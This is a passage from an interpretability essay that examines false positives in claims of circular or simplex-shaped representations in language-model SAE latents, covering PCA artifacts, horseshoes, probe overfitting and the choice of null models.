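A model can use a circle to identify the day without calculating by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February.

They confirmed this by moving part of the model's internal state between prompts. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The addition happens around layer 18, but a circle for the answer does not reliably appear at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25.

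An earlier result for Llama 3 8B fits this account. When Engels and colleagues broke down the model's activations on month problems, they needed a component for whether the answer was an odd or even month. Ordinary addition supplies this component, since a sum of 14 and the month it corresponds to, 2, are both even, but a circle with a period of twelve months doesn't.

This does not contradict the circle interventions, which changed the day or month where it appears in the prompt. The circle there could serve as a label that the model looks up before it adds. Such a label only has to distinguish seven days or twelve months, so the values in between don't need to be meaningful.

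Testing for tiling by intervention would require changing the latents one at a time. If two latents capture the ring, switching one off should distort the reconstruction of almost every day. Switching off the Monday latent should affect Monday but not Thursday if each latent covers one day. The test would also need an input between days, such as late Monday evening, for which the model's answer depends on both the Monday and Tuesday latents, to distinguish seven tiles from seven discrete latents.

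## Where the tests give false positives

Seven discrete latents, one for each day of the week, can form a ring on a plot even when every pair is equally far apart. PCA can also produce arcs and loops from vectors that merely have an order, and a search through thousands of clusters will find some rings by chance. Further checks can detect most of these false positives, but each kind needs a different check.

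### Seven equidistant latents

Suppose an SAE has one latent for each day of the week, and the seven decoder vectors share a day-of-the-week component that gives every pair a cosine similarity of 0.5. Monday is then as close to Thursday as to Tuesday. The cosine matrix has one eigenvalue of 4 and six of 0.5. PCA subtracts the average vector, which removes the large eigenvalue and leaves the six equal ones. The vectors lie at the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart.

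With six equal values, the data do not determine which plane PCA returns. One possible plane gives day k the coordinates cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), up to scale, so the seven vectors projected onto it form a regular heptagon in calendar order. Numbering the days in a different cyclic order gives another plane with a regular heptagon in that order, so the six-dimensional space contains such a plane for each of the 360 cyclic orders.

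In a real dictionary, small irregularities determine which plane PCA selects. If they are random, the days appear in random order around the plot, but a tiny effect that follows the calendar is enough to put them in calendar order. For example, raising the cosine between neighbouring days from 0.50 to 0.52 changes the six equal eigenvalues to 0.525, 0.525, 0.491, 0.491, 0.464 and 0.464. Without other noise, PCA then returns an exact heptagon in calendar order, although the days are still almost equidistant.

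The share of variance in the first two principal components distinguishes this case from a flat ring. In a flat ring, those components hold all the variance that remains after subtracting the average. They hold a third of it for equidistant siblings, and 35% for the siblings with slightly closer neighbours. A plot of a ring should therefore include the share of the cluster's variance it shows.

This check can wrongly reject a manifold that bends strongly. For example, seven evenly spaced vectors on the closed curve that winds through three perpendicular planes have a cosine of −1/6 between every pair, so they form a regular simplex, just as seven equidistant discrete siblings do. The two sets therefore have the same spectrum once the average is subtracted. More latents would separate the two cases, because twelve vectors on the curve fit in six dimensions, while twelve equidistant siblings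 need eleven.

Probes can create a ring even more easily than PCA. A linear map with an offset can send the seven corners of a simplex to any seven points in a plane, so a circular probe fits equidistant siblings perfectly in whatever order the researcher specifies. Training the probe on six days of the week and testing it on the seventh distinguishes these siblings from a real flat ring. If the ring is real, the probe puts the seventh day in the right place. If the siblings are equidistant, the fit with the smallest weights puts it on the opposite side of the centre, at a sixth of the radius. The circular probes of Engels and colleagues are less open to this objection because the evidence came from interventions on the model rather than from how well the probes fitted.

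### Arcs and loops from PCA

An order without any circle can also look circular. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied random walks, in which each point equals the previous one plus a random step. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the position on component k after t of n steps is proportional to

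(1/k) cos(πkt/n)

and the component holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore holds 61% and the second 15%. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself, and the middle two thirds of the walk form a closed loop. A walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely. The steps had no preferred direction, so the loop reflects only the fact that each point is close to the one before it.

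A cluster built by following nearest neighbours can be a chain in which each decoder vector resembles the next but the first and last have little in common. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 may be an example of a misleading loop. They look circular in components 3 and 4, but Modell and colleagues found that they form an open curve. If the first component measures intensity, components 3 and 4 are the second and third components of the timeline, and a random walk also forms a loop in its second and third components.

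Statisticians have known a related pattern for decades as the horseshoe. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They measured the distance between two members by how often they disagreed, and compressed large distances because these are less reliable. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match a given table as closely as possible. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

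If politicians are spaced evenly along a straight line from left to right, a method that reconstructs their positions from a table of pairwise distances recovers the line when the distances are exact. If the table is accurate only for nearby politicians, the method bends the line into a horseshoe. The order along the curve is real, but the bend comes from the way similarity decreases with distance.

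Cosine similarity between latents can fade in the same way. On a long timeline, two narrow tiles may have a cosine near zero whether they are 30 or 80 years apart. PCA only rotates and projects the decoder vectors, so the curve it shows is really present in them, even though the variable they represent is a straight line.

Comparing the first and last vectors in the sequence helps to tell a horseshoe from a ring. They are as similar as any other neighbours in a ring, but among the least similar pairs in a horseshoe. The comparison has to use the full vectors because the ends of a horseshoe can nearly touch on the plot. Another clue is that an evenly spaced ring has equal variance along its first two principal components, whereas a long random walk has four times as much variance along the first as along the second.

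Surfaces have a similar problem. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human gene frequencies across continents and found gradients and wave-like patterns. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, reproduced such patterns in simulations where neighbouring populations exchange migrants at equal rates. The first two components are typically perpendicular gradients, and the next two resemble a saddle and a mound. A saddle-shaped surface among latents for places would therefore be evidence of little more than nearby places having similar latents.

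A single signal is enough to produce a loop. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped curve over time, but with slightly different delays because they come from different recording sessions. For a small delay τ, the response of neuron i is approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z is the curve, z′ is its slope and aᵢ is the strength of the response. PCA finds components close to the curve and its slope. Plotted against each other, they leave zero, go round and return to zero.

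Reconstructing from only some of the latents can also give a false positive. Suppose a search collects only the latents for 1940 to 1960 from a longer timeline. Their reconstruction is close to zero in 1935 and again in 1965, so it traces a loop through the origin. Dividing each point by its distance from the origin opens the loop, because the points for 1940 and 1960 then lie at opposite ends of an arc.

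Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, point out that very different datasets can have the same principal components. Their examples are a normally distributed cloud, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur. They were commenting on work by Shinn, who found that PCA extracts oscillations from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time.

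### Choosing clusters and planes by eye

Researchers who look at enough plots are likely to find some rings that appear by chance. Four principal components give six planes. If a cluster without circular structure looks like a ring in a given plane 1% of the time, and the planes are independent, it has about a 6% chance of looking like a ring in at least one. Engels and colleagues inspected 500 clusters for GPT-2 and 2,000 for Mistral 7B. If none of them had circular structure, we would expect about 29 false rings for GPT-2 and 117 for Mistral 7B. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true rate depends on how strict the viewer is.

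A known order greatly reduces this risk, especially for months, since twelve items almost never fall into the correct cyclic order by chance. The risk is higher for clusters whose variable is not known in advance, because the viewer sees an arc first and then looks for something that changes along it. The cluster of dashes on Michaud's list, for example, follows a variable that few people would have predicted. The interpretation may well be right, but a fair test would fix the variable and the plane before plotting new text.

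One can measure the false-positive rate by mixing null clusters with the real ones and hiding which is which. The planes for the null clusters need to be chosen in the same way as those for the real clusters. If 40 of 1,000 real clusters and 10 of 1,000 null clusters pass, roughly a quarter of those 40 are probably false positives. Showing that a single cluster is exceptional takes far more null clusters. To keep the overall chance of a false positive below 5% when testing 1,000 clusters, each needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. This requires at least 19,999 null clusters, none of which scores as high as the real one.

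### Rings from word statistics

Some rings pass all these checks because they really exist in the model, even though the items on them are discrete. Month names, for example, form a circle because of how often they occur together in text. According to Prieto and colleagues, their autoencoder gives "December" and "Christmas" similar directions because the words often appear in the same passage, so "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel.

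Words with an order but no cycle behave similarly. The first ten Roman numerals, for example, were also arranged in order in the compressed space. As the autoencoder gained dimensions, the months became perpendicular to one another and lost their ring, but the numerals stayed in order.

A language model may keep a ring of discrete words however wide the model is, because predicting the next word depends on which words go together. Karkada and colleagues derive the month circle for word embeddings that have enough dimensions to reproduce the co-occurrence table in full. Those embeddings are trained to match the co-occurrences, whereas an autoencoder with enough room can give each word its own direction.

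*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries. If the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words stay the same under a group of rearrangements, that group determines the form of the embeddings. For the months of the year, the rearrangements shift every month by the same interval. For major and minor chords, they are the transpositions and inversions of music theory, which explain why the circle of fifths appears in learned chord embeddings. Chords can mislead a test for manifold tiling because C major and G major are neighbours on that circle, but there is no major chord between them.

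Whether a ring of weekday or month names is a false positive depends on the claim. The ring is a true positive for the claim that the model arranges the names in a ring, whatever caused it. It is a false positive for tiling if the model represents nothing between the names, because seven or twelve discrete latents then account for the whole ring. A claim that the model calculates with the ring needs separate evidence from interventions.

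Prieto and colleagues offer a way to identify rings that come from correlations. They call a feature *presence-coding* if it records whether something is there, and *value-coding* if a linear probe can read a number from it, such as a coordinate. If a structure matches how often its features occur together, those features may be presence-coding. A structure that appears when the inputs are uncorrelated must have a cause other than correlation.

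They tested the second case with a small network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not produce a map. A probe trained on some of the cities still predicted the locations of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

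The distinction is harder to apply to months in ordinary text, where the names are correlated and the time of year also varies continuously. The season probably drives the correlations, since Karkada and colleagues could recover the order of the months from co-occurrences with highly seasonal words alone, but not from co-occurrences with the number words "one" to "seventeen". A ring that matches the word statistics could therefore reflect either the correlations between names or the continuous time of year. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two in realistic data to future work.

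The spectrum of a ring from word statistics also differs from the ideal. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between two dates, which adds smaller waves to the main circle. The table applies this and the earlier calculations to seven vectors, showing the shares of variance after subtracting the average and assuming even spacing in any ring.

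| Arrangement of seven vectors | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | 50% | 50% |
| Ring with exponentially fading similarity | up to 33% | up to 33% |
| Random walk in many dimensions | 63% | 17% |
| Siblings with slightly closer neighbours | 18% | 18% |
| Equidistant siblings | 17% | 17% |

A low share therefore does not prove a false positive. As similarity fades faster, the second row approaches the last, and a real but faint ring becomes impossible to tell from siblings with slightly closer neighbours.

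### Triangles in Gemma 2 9B

Levinson is one of the few researchers who have compared clusters of decoder vectors with null clusters. Levinson looked for triangles and other simplexes instead of rings, because a simplex is a natural way to represent uncertainty. If a text could be in any of three states, a model can represent their probabilities as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and a point inside represents a mixture. The mixture's three weights, which add up to 1, are the point's barycentric coordinates.

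Bhalla and colleagues treat tiling as a way for an SAE to represent a manifold, whereas Levinson treats it as the unwanted explanation. Several latents may cover different regions of some shared variable and so fill out a triangle, even though the model does not represent any mixture. Levinson calls this a "tiling artifact" and argues that a single latent would then predict the model's output as well as the coordinates do.

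Levinson clustered the decoder vectors by shared subspace, then used a small autoencoder called AANet to fit simplexes with two to seven corners to each cluster's restricted reconstructions. Thirteen clusters passed the screening, and each had a clear bend in its error curve, at three corners for eleven of them and at four for the other two.

For the null clusters, Levinson divided the latents at random into groups with the same distribution of sizes as the real clusters. Three of these groups passed the screening, compared with 13 real clusters. If real and null groups were equally likely to pass, a split at least this lopsided in favour of the real clusters would occur about 1% of the time. This is good evidence that the real clusters differ from random groups, but some difference was to be expected, because the clustering algorithm selects vectors that lie close to a low-dimensional space.

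The main test compares predictions of the next token.

1. Choose the 50 tokens whose log-probability varies most across the samples.
2. For each token, predict the log-probability from the barycentric coordinates with a linear model.
3. Make the same prediction from each latent on its own and keep the best result.
4. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the coordinates do better across the 50 tokens.

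Levinson ran the test separately on samples near the corners and samples from the interior. Of the 13 real clusters, three passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two passed both, so five passed at least one. The coordinates' advantage over the best latent was often modest. In one cluster of 26 latents that passed both, the average R² near the corners was 0.612 for the coordinates and 0.539 for the best latent. In the interior, the averages were 0.235 and 0.160.

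None of the three null clusters passed either test. The results table's caption says that one passed in the interior, but this appears to be an error. The table gives a p-value of 1.00 for all three, with the coordinates winning on none of the 50 tokens, and the text repeatedly says that no null cluster passed.

Five of the 13 real clusters passed and none of the other three did, which is weak evidence. If passing were unrelated to whether a cluster is real, all five that passed would be real 29% of the time. The p-values within clusters, some below 10⁻¹⁵, do not strengthen this evidence. They come from comparing 50 tokens on the same samples, so they measure how consistent the advantage is within one cluster, and they are calculated as if the tokens were independent, which they probably are not.

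The null clusters also differ in size from the real ones, with 17, 47 and 51 latents compared with 4 to 26. The test keeps the best latent for each token, so a larger cluster has more chances of including a good one, and the coordinates are less likely to outperform it. But size does not obviously explain the results among the real clusters, because three of the five that passed have at least 22 latents.

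The test is also unreliable as a filter for tiling. Suppose seven tiles divide a circle, only one fires at a time, and a token's log-probability varies as the cosine of the angle. The best single tile then explains a third of the variance, while the circle's two coordinates explain all of it, so this tiling would easily pass the test. The test can rule out that one latent is enough, but not that several latents tile the variable.

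Levinson also steered the model towards each corner, using three durations and three strengths, and had a second language model judge whether the continuation matched the corner's description. Each cluster's reported score is for its best combination of duration and strength. Eight real clusters had clear enough descriptions for this test, and they scored between 0.118 and 0.419. The three null clusters scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358. The second-best real cluster scored 0.356, just below the best null cluster. If real and null clusters were equally likely to score well, the highest of the eleven scores would still come from a real cluster 73% of the time.

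The cluster that scored 0.419 has six latents and seems to concern grammatical person. Levinson stresses that it is the only cluster where prediction and steering agree, but no other cluster could have shown this agreement, because the other four that passed the prediction test lacked descriptions clear enough for steering.

Its latents also resemble discrete categories more than a mixture. At each corner, a single latent supplies at least 97% of the cluster's activation. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, the coordinates predicted worse than the best latent (average R² of −0.003 against 0.093). The main latent at the first-person corner has an automatic label about non-profit organisations and donations, which does not suggest grammatical person. Levinson presents the results as preliminary and says confirming them would require texts whose underlying state is known.

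### Choosing a null model

Comparing a cluster with random groups of latents is a weak test when an algorithm chose the cluster's members for their similarity. Suppose a cluster of 24 latents consists of three tight clumps of eight, with a cosine of 0.9 within each clump and 0.5 between clumps. After subtracting the average, its first two principal components account for 76% of the variance. In a random group of 24 decoder vectors from GPT-2 small, they would account for little more than 10%. The cluster would therefore pass the test even though it contains three clumps rather than a ring.

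Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, when they searched recordings for groups of neurons that fire together. *Efficient Identification of Assembly Neurons within Massively Parallel Spike Trains* argues that a null model should cover every alternative to the property being tested, and that results should be judged against the alternative most likely to imitate that property. Otherwise, a significant result may come from something unrelated that the null model left out. *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations* adds that simple null models make significant patterns much easier to find, and that the data may deviate from these models for several reasons.

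The following table compares null models for a cluster of decoder vectors. Each null cluster should have the same number of latents as the real one.

| Null model | What it preserves | What a real cluster shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | Size only | Its latents are related |
| Groups with the same average cosine | Overall similarity | The similarity has a pattern, which may be clumps |
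| Each vector turned at random around the shared direction | The shared component | There is structure beyond that component |
| Random vectors with the same PCA spectrum | The number of dimensions | The arrangement within those dimensions is unusual |
| Each latent's activations shuffled across tokens | Decoder vectors and firing rates | The latents' firing is related |
| Tuning curves reassigned among the latents | Decoder vectors and the set of curves | The order of the vectors matches the order of the inputs |

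Rotating each vector separately directly tests a cluster against equidistant siblings. In a high-dimensional space, the randomised parts are almost perpendicular to each other, so an ideal ring with a² = 0.5 becomes a set of siblings with cosines close to 0.5. Rotating the whole cluster together would be useless because it leaves every cosine unchanged.

Matching the spectrum is stricter, but the fixed length of decoder vectors complicates it. Unit vectors in three dimensions that have the same component along a shared direction must lie on a circle. If the null model preserves all of this, only the spacing and order around the circle are left to test. Even spacing would still be informative, because seven points placed at random on a circle leave a gap wider than a quarter turn 93% of the time.

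Shuffling activations has a different weakness. Latents for discrete categories exclude one another, and shuffling each latent separately destroys this exclusion, so these latents would beat the null model without being tiles. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* describes a similar difficulty with neural recordings, where shuffling time points preserves the number of dimensions but not the smoothness of the signals, and shuffling task conditions does the reverse. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) includes a shuffle control in its software for finding rings and toruses in such recordings. For latents, reassigning whole tuning curves is more specific, because it keeps the exclusion and overlap between curves and breaks only their link to the decoder vectors.

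A better null model can change the outcome a lot. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* compares rotating patterns of brain activity with artificial data that have the same averages and the same correlations across time, neurons and conditions, because apparent rotations can arise by chance in complex recordings. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotations that were significant against such data lost significance when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the few muscle and movement signals. Two of Levinson's null clusters are about twice as large as the largest real one, which leaves a similar question open.

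Beating a null model also does not show that a group has a function. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, applied the Ising method of Bhalla and colleagues to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its subnetworks on each token, Xu sorted the inputs by which subnetworks they used and clustered the heads within each set. These clusters matched known head types 3.05 standard deviations better than clusters from randomly sorted inputs. But when Xu switched off the selected group of heads, the model's predictions improved.

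In two ordinary models, switching off the selected groups did more damage than switching off random groups of the same size. In one of them, OLMo 1B, removing the five selected heads raised the loss on an artificial task by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for five random sets from the same layer. The equivalent test for an SAE would remove a suspected ring from the activations and compare the damage with that from removing clusters of equal size and similar activation.

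For weekdays, the hardest null model to rule out is a set of discrete categories with a natural order, because it is the most likely to imitate a tiling. Roman numerals could serve as these categories for open curves, and musical chords for rings. According to *Efficient Identification of Assembly Neurons within Massively Parallel Spike Trains*, significance becomes almost unattainable when the null model can generate nearly the same data as the hypothesis. Seven ordered categories can have decoder vectors with exactly the same cosines as seven tiles, so telling them apart also requires the latents' activations.
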